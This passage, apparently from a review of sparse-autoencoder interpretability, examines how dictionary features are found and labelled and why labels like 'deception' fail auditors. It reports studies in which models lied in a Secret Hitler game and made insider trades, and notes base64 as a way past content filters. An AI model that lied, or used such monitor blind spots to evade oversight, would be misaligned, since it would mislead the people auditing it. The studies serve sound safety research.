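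The sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary of animals. Take an animal for which all fifty numbers equal 1, and assume that the numbers' directions are at right angles and have length one. The dictionary of numbers needs fifty units at strength 1, so its penalty is 50λ. The whole activation has length √50, or about 7.1, so a single animal unit pointing the same way can reproduce it at strength 7.1, for a penalty of 7.1λ. An SAE that keeps only the *k* largest units also reproduces this activation better with the dictionary of animals. With *k* = 20, it would have to drop thirty of the fifty number units, while one animal unit is enough to reproduce the whole activation.

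The giraffe unit would be easy to understand. It would be active whenever the user asked for a giraffe, and turning it up would make the network draw one, because its direction carries a giraffe's values for all fifty numbers. It would therefore pass a test of its label and a steering test. But the drawing layers use neck length, body size and the other numbers, and studying the giraffe unit wouldn't show what any of them does. The dictionary could also mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the network could draw a forbidden creature. A creature that never appeared in the SAE's training data would have no unit, but the network might still be able to draw it.

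Another participant replied that a language model, unlike the animal network, does a huge number of tasks but only about one on any given text. Neck length is irrelevant during a Latin translation, so even the true variables would be inactive most of the time. An SAE also has a limited number of units. If it uses a thousand on individual animals, it has fewer left for Latin, so representing the fifty variables instead may be more efficient. By this argument, the danger grows with the size of the dictionary, because a larger SAE has more units available for individual animals.

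A third participant's team had tested whether SAEs merely pick up patterns in the text. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Most units followed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. SAEs for the trained model looked much better, so their features do reflect something the model learned, though they may still not be the units the model computes with.

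### No single correct dictionary

If SAEs recovered a model's own variables, SAEs of different sizes should recover the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

To test completeness, researchers inserted units from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) one at a time into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the unit contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the unit duplicated information already there, so the researchers replaced the corresponding older units with the new one. They tested eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 units in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match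 in the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE made larger errors on text where that unit was active.

The researchers trained a *meta-SAE* to test whether the units can be divided. It reconstructs the directions of another SAE's units instead of a model's activations. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the units of smaller SAEs, which suggests that some units in larger SAEs combine simpler ones, as expected from the animal example.

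These parts are not necessarily the model's own variables either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is also trained to produce sparse descriptions. Researchers would need to intervene on GPT-2 to find out whether it computes with "Einstein" or with "famous" and "German" separately. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they advise researchers to try several sizes of SAE and choose the one that suits the task.

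Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They counted a feature as shared if an algorithm paired the same two units both by what activates them and by what they contribute to the reconstruction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) With nine smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

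Many of the unmatched units were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model using its label could identify the texts that activated it with 86.5% accuracy. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those that keep only the *k* most active units. Earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features matched. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

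Two dictionaries can hold the same information in different units, so a missing unit is only weak evidence that the information is missing. If an auditor finds no unit for a hidden goal, a dictionary trained from another seed might still have one. Positive findings are also hard to check, because an outsider who trains a new SAE may not find a developer's "sabotage feature" even if the developer reported it honestly.

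### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, one unit in a small SAE becomes several narrower units in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a unit for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE it split into three units, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. People sometimes use base64 to get forbidden requests past a filter. An auditor who found only the unit for letters might label it "base64" and build an alarm on it that would miss the other two kinds.

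*Feature absorption* leaves gaps in when a general unit activates. Paulo and Belrose describe a unit for words starting with L and another for "lion". The L unit should also be active on "lion", but it may be off because the lion unit already encodes the first letter.

Suppose the activation for "lion" consists of a "starts with L" direction and an "animal" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. Using two separate units gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while using one unit that points between the two directions gives √2λ, or about 1.4λ. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty on every "lion" by using the single unit and switching the general one off.

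Absorption would be a particular problem for an auditor using a unit labelled "deception". If a common kind of deception, such as inventing test results, had its own unit, the general unit might not activate on those cases. The auditor couldn't find this gap by reading the texts that activate the general unit, since all of them would involve deception. They would need a separate collection of deceptive texts to check which ones fail to activate it.

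### One count, two descriptions

Researchers can sometimes describe the same computation accurately in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains. To predict a line break, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is about 50. A short word like "tin" would fit, but the next word is "aluminum", so the model starts a new line.

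The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far in a line. One was active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next from roughly 45 to 65, so identifying the exact count requires knowing which are active and how strongly. They also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Position on the curve gives the count, and the ten features lie at points along it. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

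The curve makes the next step, estimating the space left on the line, much easier to explain. The line width has its own curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset. Each of these heads responds strongly when the end of the line is a certain distance away, and several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate. Without the curves, a researcher would have to list how strongly every count feature interacts with every width feature. Ten of each would mean a hundred numbers per head, all describing one rotation. This extra work is the complexity tax that Gurnee and colleagues associate with dictionary features.

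The researchers understood the counting heads well enough to build a kind of optical illusion. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Adding "@@" to ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next line break. With most of the 180 character pairs they tried, the line break remained the most likely prediction.

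The researchers probably wouldn't have found the curve without the discrete features. They had started with probes but made no progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model represented or where. A linear probe could even have misled them, since it explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count although the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. The features pointed them to the right quantities, but they understood what the features meant only after testing them on specially made text.

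Researchers could draw the curve because people already know how to count characters. Few concepts in a safety audit have an established measure like this. If a model represents how likely it is that it's in a test, that estimate might also be spread over several features. If so, an auditor watching only one of them would see it rise and then fall as the model became more certain that it was in a test.

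### Do more capable models have more understandable features?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how well people understand the features of six image networks. Two were *supervised*, meaning their developers trained them to sort images into categories people had chosen. The other four were *foundation models*, which learn from images alone or from images with captions and then serve many purposes.

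The researchers trained an SAE on each network and picked the features that mattered most to its classification of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did so too, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks:

- For *localizability*, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 is chance.
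- For *nameability*, which the paper calls semanticity, they described the feature in a few words. One score measures how well the description fits the images, according to a separate model, and another measures how far different people's descriptions agree.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Training | Localizability | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
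|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on both tasks. The confidence ratings are more worrying for auditors, because people felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features were the hardest to locate and produced the least agreement.

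Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher. Networks that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass, also scored higher. Agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was much better than DINOv2 on localizability, so developers may be able to improve legibility deliberately.

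Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between capability and interpretability, and conclude that the two are unrelated. Their sample of only six networks is weak evidence for that conclusion. On image classification and on dividing images into regions, the correlations with all three measures of interpretability were negative, between about −0.5 and −0.8, so a tradeoff remains possible. The supervised networks also had an advantage, since their training rewarded them for separating categories that already have names. The results still count against the idea that features automatically become easier to understand as models improve.

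### Concepts without a human equivalent

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have features that work well for the task but make little sense to people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the set of concepts a machine can understand, *C*ₘ, with the set people can understand, *C*ₕ. If *C*ₘ lies entirely within *C*ₕ, people already have every concept they need to understand the machine. If it doesn't, people could learn many of the missing concepts with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* only for those that no explanation could get across.

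Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts (those people can't understand) matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. They argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true, because researchers can't explain a model whose main concepts they can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of systems for others to define.

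Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people are general-purpose explainers in the same way and could understand any machine concept if they had enough time, notes and tools.

The analogy has a gap, however, because being able to follow any procedure doesn't guarantee being able to understand it, and the conjecture is about understanding. Someone with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answer. Auditors also don't have "enough time" before a release. And the weak form could be true without covering the rare behaviours that audits are meant to find.

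Alien concepts are also hard to recognise. An SAE unit that nobody can interpret might represent one, but it might also be an artefact of the random seed, or one of several units that make sense only together. The ten character-counting features puzzled their discoverers at first, but the concept behind them turned out to be familiar.

### Whether the two sets converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which gives a reason to expect that capable machines will tend to arrive at the concepts people already use. If they did, alien concepts would be less of a concern. Most details of the world have little influence at a distance, and a few summaries capture most of the influence that remains. For example, knowing the temperature of a gas helps a lot in predicting how it will affect a nearby object, while knowing the exact position of each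 molecule adds almost nothing. Any person or network that has to make predictions with limited resources should therefore find temperature useful.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper from MIT, reports that as neural networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when one network learned from images and another from text. The paper proposes that all of these networks are approaching the same statistical model of the world.

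Chess provides some of the best evidence that models and people converge on the same concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, and that many of these became readable around when its opening play was improving fastest. As with BERT and phrase boundaries, a successful probe doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

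Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that machine and human concepts will not keep converging. They think the gap appeared to narrow because machines were catching up with people, and that it will widen again as machines become superhuman. They also point to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that seem meaningless to people but completely alter a model's answer. A model that shared our concepts presumably wouldn't react so strongly to them.

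Superhuman ability doesn't necessarily require new concepts, though. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A chess program that looked thirty moves ahead would beat everyone even if it used only familiar concepts.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. What a network learns for one task often helps with another, which suggests that it has learned concepts of general use. But adversarial examples suggest that networks also learn non-human concepts, as does the finding that image networks rely on textures that predict the right answer but that people don't use.

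The two convergence hypotheses are also less useful to auditors than they seem. Networks could converge on the same features without those features matching human concepts, and the vision study found that the kind of general-purpose networks that should be converging were less legible. The argument from nature is strongest for concepts like temperature, whose usefulness doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Many of an auditor's concepts are more like manipulation, and it is much less clear that the structure of the world determines where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

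### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If machines have concepts that people lack, people may still be able to learn them. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a sparse direction **v** that was at least as strong in the preferred line at every step:

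$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations in the preferred line and the worse line, and minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the direction simple. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) The researchers kept a direction only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if positions chosen with it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions.

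The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
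| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. They solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, which raised their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24. Everyone received the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end. The preprint said the results "show" an improvement, while the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says they "suggest" one.

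The players' comments suggest that they had learned something. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by switching play from one side of the board to the other. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles at first and two out of four afterwards, and described one of AlphaZero's ideas as "not natural". The teaching didn't convey another concept, which involved valuing space over material. A player who had found one of that concept's moves before the teaching missed a later one.

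The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions. Schut and colleagues offer only a rough description of one concept, as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. This is encouraging for explanatory optimism, since it suggests that people can learn a concept they have no word for. It is less useful for an audit, because the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, the concepts came from a game with clear rules, and they could check their answers against AlphaZero's moves. An auditor trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from a language model would have no such answers to check against, and would still need to explain the finding to people who hadn't studied the examples.

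### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend inventing words, or *neologisms*, both for human concepts that people want to teach a model and for machine concepts that people want to learn. One benefit is that a new word discourages wishful thinking. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentimentₘ" instead would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same precaution would make sense for a feature labelled "deception".

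One objection to coining new words is that a longer description can always stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but compare it to living without the word "house" and describing one every time. An audit report that runs to hundreds of pages has room for a long description, but finding a correct one is harder than fitting it in.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a working method. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" paired with answers that have the desired property. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, they trained words for seven simple properties, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model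 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

The researchers could then ask the model what the word meant. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on a description. The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether they had the same effect. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire achieved 83% of the word's effect on average, while the best single-word synonyms achieved 39%.

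This check measures whether a description works on the model, not whether it would inform a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" makes little sense in English, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Longer descriptions can also be hard for people to interpret. The compiled description of a word that produced wrong answers asked for random words, truncated sentences and misspellings. It produced even more wrong answers than the training examples, but a reader wouldn't guess from it that the concept was simply "wrong".

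Most of these words convey human concepts to the model. One experiment partly did the reverse, using a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. No everyday word describes that property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. People could use the word to control the property, but they didn't learn from it what made an answer more probable.

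*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses invented words to keep unwanted traits out of a model. Researchers first teach a frozen model a new word for the trait. They then use that word as the entire system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) while training the model further, and remove it before release. The reasoning is that if the prompt already calls for the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's ordinary behaviour. For this purpose, the word only has to work on the model, but an auditor's word must also be clear enough for people to look at a new transcript and agree whether it applies.

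## How features get their labels and what the labels get wrong

Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, has about 32,000 features at each of 32 layers, or roughly a million altogether. That is too many for people to label, so language models write the labels. An auditor who searches such a collection for "deception" is therefore relying on another model's guesses about what each feature represents.

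### From example texts to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure:

1. They run a large body of text through the model and collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. They ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what the passages share, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They assemble a test set of 100 passages. Half activate the feature, at varying strengths, and half are random passages that don't.
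4. They give the label to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing earns 0.5.

Other versions require predictions of how strong each activation is, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Peng and colleagues also mention a reverse method, in which a language model writes new text containing the concept and researchers check whether the feature activates on it.

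The choice of texts affects both the label and its score. Suppose a feature responds to all hot drinks, but most strongly to espresso. The 15 strongest passages all mention espresso, so the feature is labeled "espresso", which is too narrow. If the test also uses only the strongest passages, the label gets a perfect score. A label that is too broad, such as "food and drink", can score just as well if the passages used for comparison are random, because few of them mention food or drink. Including passages that activate the feature weakly would show that the first label is too narrow, and including passages about soup would show that the second is too broad. Peng and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to choose the texts, and argue that the choice should depend on what people will use the concepts for.

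Even on a well-chosen test, a score can't show whether a label describes what the feature captures or something that tends to appear with it. Šekrst and Geld repeat this warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure, for neurons in GPT-2. If all the espresso passages came from café reviews, the label "café reviews" would score well, and the error would show up only when someone tested the feature on other text about espresso, such as a coffee machine manual.

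### A high score and a poor detector

A label's score can differ greatly from its value to an auditor. In a hypothetical case, an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, 50 of them deceptive, and a feature labelled "deception".

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Honest | 200 | 9,750 | 9,950 |

The feature's *recall*, the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive, is 10 out of 210, or about 5%.

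Suppose the 10 deceptive transcripts produce the feature's 10 strongest activations, and someone scores the label on those 10 plus 10 random transcripts that don't activate the feature. Only 0.4% of the transcripts that don't activate it are deceptive, so all 10 random ones will almost certainly be honest. Anyone who can recognise deception would then classify all 20 correctly, and the label would look perfect.

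Sampling from activations of every strength would reveal the false alarms. Of 50 random transcripts that activate the feature, only two or three would be deceptive, so the label would be correct in about 52 out of 100 cases, which is barely better than guessing.

That test would still not reveal the missed cases. If the feature activated only on the same 10 deceptive transcripts, its label would score almost perfectly however anyone sampled the activations, yet the feature would miss 40 of the 50. Absorption can produce this pattern, and random examples where the feature is silent are very unlikely to reveal it when the concept is rare. An auditor with enough transcripts already known to be deceptive could measure recall, but could also use them to train a probe and wouldn't need the label.

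### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked some of Llama Scope's labels by hand. They looked at which words activated a feature and what happened when they turned it up or down.

Several labels matched how their features behaved. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences that were increasingly relevant to coffee. Steering the model by turning the feature up changed the favourite drink it named from a margarita to coffee. Labels for regret and mourning, for phrases like "would have", and for making lists also matched their features' activations and the effects of steering.

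Other labels didn't fully match what activated their features. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on a photographer's exposure settings. One labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down and prompted the model about a funeral, it used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Automatic scoring would probably pass the "coffee" label, because ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins.

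Another feature's label mentioned drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but the feature activated on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including poison, and not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature labelled as discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Perhaps it got that label because climate passages happened to be among its strongest activations.

Labels can also make features seem more different than they are. Layer 18 has five features with coffee-related labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, but the intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Conversely, three features at different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded differently to the same text and had different effects when steered.

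These hand-picked examples don't give an error rate for labels in general, and Ronge and colleagues don't present them as representative. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use the features where safety is critical. That seems right for an auditor who relies on a label without testing it, but a researcher who planned to spend a week studying the "coff" feature would soon notice that it activates on mentions of coffins.

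### Deception labels when models lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labels for deception, a concept that auditors care about. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a transcript of earlier rounds, the role of the fascists' hidden leader, and an instruction to play ruthlessly. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

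The researchers examined a Gemma model with Gemma Scope, another public collection of SAEs. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

They then tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the political factions with snails and slugs, and adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, secrecy and identity. Turning down the features labelled as deception did not make the model tell the truth. Even with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its minimum, the model kept saying it was a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same tool did work on simpler concepts, since turning down a banana feature kept the model from mentioning bananas. In a few cases, steering did affect the lying. Suppressing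 three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence, and turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

One possible explanation is that the labels accurately describe what a text is about. The texts that strongly activate "deception and betrayal" may be stories and articles about deception. A model pretending to be a Snail isn't discussing deception, and its words are much like those of an honest Snail, so a feature that tracks deception as a topic would probably not activate. An auditor would then be wrong to read "deception" as "this model is deceiving someone".

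In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that created an opportunity for insider trading, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. Plots of the SAE activations showed the trades and refusals in separate clusters. They conclude that unlabelled activations may contain useful information about risk that the labels miss.

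This is much weaker evidence than it appears. Among the features that best separated the two groups were "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These are topics, and the prompts combined different wordings, so the clusters may reflect that wording. The researchers also used the same 149 prompts to pick the features with the largest differences, and among about 65,000 features some large differences would appear by chance. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it.

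The game experiment was also limited, because the researchers had no paid computing and ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. They call their findings preliminary. But one clear lie told while the "deception" feature is inactive is enough to show that an inactive feature doesn't prove the model is being honest.

### What activates a feature and what it does

The usual label describes the texts that activate a feature, not how the feature changes the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two separately. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that the feature would most directly promote. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

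The *output score* measures whether the feature really promotes the listed tokens. The researchers turn the feature up strongly while the model reads "In my experience,". They take the best-ranked token on the list, with rank *r* and probability *p*, and calculate

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A score near 1 means that turning up the feature makes a listed token almost certain to come next.

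One feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Arad and colleagues turned it up moderately, with no useful effect. At higher strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

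The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both, and those in the middle layers tended to score low on both. The low scores there may partly reflect the measure, which captures only direct effects on particular words. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic concentrated on a middle layer because it expected to find the most abstract features there. If that expectation is right, the features that most interest auditors may be the ones whose effects are hardest to predict from either list of words.

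Arad and colleagues also defend SAEs against results from AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE features had proved poor at steering. They argue that this was partly because researchers had picked features by what activates them. Excluding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept still scored much higher, at about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the argument about selection. Across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activity correlated best with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

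Labels could describe how a feature affects the model's output as well as what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two ways of writing labels from a feature's outputs, and finds that combining them with the usual method works best. Sometimes the combination reveals a meaning that neither description shows alone. For example, one neuron responds to both a password cracker and a Gospel author, which makes sense only once someone notices that it makes the model more likely to output the name "John".

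A label for a feature's effect assumes that the feature has one main effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 different contexts. In each context *c*, they recorded the change Δ⁽ᶜ⁾ in the model's scores for every possible next token. One of their measures is the average similarity between pairs of changes:

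$$C = \text{average over pairs } a \neq b \text{ of } \cos\left(\Delta^{(a)}, \Delta^{(b)}\right)$$

*C* is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect, varying only in size. A feature that helps the model copy words would have a much lower *C*, because removing it would make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, even though the feature does the same job in both.

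The researchers selected features that were active in at least 90% of examples of tasks such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. In one task, where the prompt pairs arbitrary trigger words with arbitrary answers, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. Yet only 3 of the 239 selected features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

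Features for facts about cities were somewhat more regular. Of the 10,632 active in enough contexts to test, about 19% had effects confined to a few directions, but only 25 features had a single consistent direction. These figures come from one layer of a small model and depend on thresholds the researchers chose. A feature that fits no pattern isn't necessarily erratic. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without being a dependable way to control it.

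A feature for deceiving people might be similar. If it supported whatever false claim the situation called for, removing it would make "Snail" less likely in the game and a false account of a trade less likely in an office. No one has found such a feature, but it would be hard to identify from a list of the texts that activate it or a list of the words it promotes.

### Scores that random features can match

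A good label score means more if features with no special connection to the model can't achieve it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in two ways, first with artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

Researchers created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features appeared often and others very rarely, as in real text. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), each with 3,200 units. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is discouraging for anyone looking for signs of a rare behaviour.

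Their second test used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with versions in which some of the weights had to stay random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On one type of SAE for Gemma, labels for the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. The partly random SAEs also scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones on two other standard tests, which measure whether single units detect known concepts and whether changing units can edit a fact without disturbing others.

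The comparison of label scores is less damaging than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. More importantly, label scores depend on when a unit activates. The encoder determines this, and its training was unrestricted in this version. SAEs whose encoder directions stayed random are a more relevant comparison, and they did much worse, with only about 30% of units scoring above 0.7.

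But 30% is still a lot for random directions. They probably produce describable units because a model gives similar activations to similar texts, so the passages furthest along any direction often have something in common. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence for an auditor that the SAE has found anything special. The number of features the auditor has looked through also matters because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some units among tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

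They cite an earlier 2025 paper whose title states its main finding, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. There, the language model itself was untrained. This seems to conflict with the Pythia-70m experiment, in which people found little of interest in SAEs for a random network. Both results could be right. A unit that responds to a single token looks dull to a person, but a label such as "the word 'bank'" is very easy to apply correctly. A label gets a high automatic score if it accurately predicts when the unit responds, whether or not it describes anything the network has learned.

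Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs themselves. If a new kind of SAE clearly beat the partly random versions, they would count that as better evidence of real feature learning.

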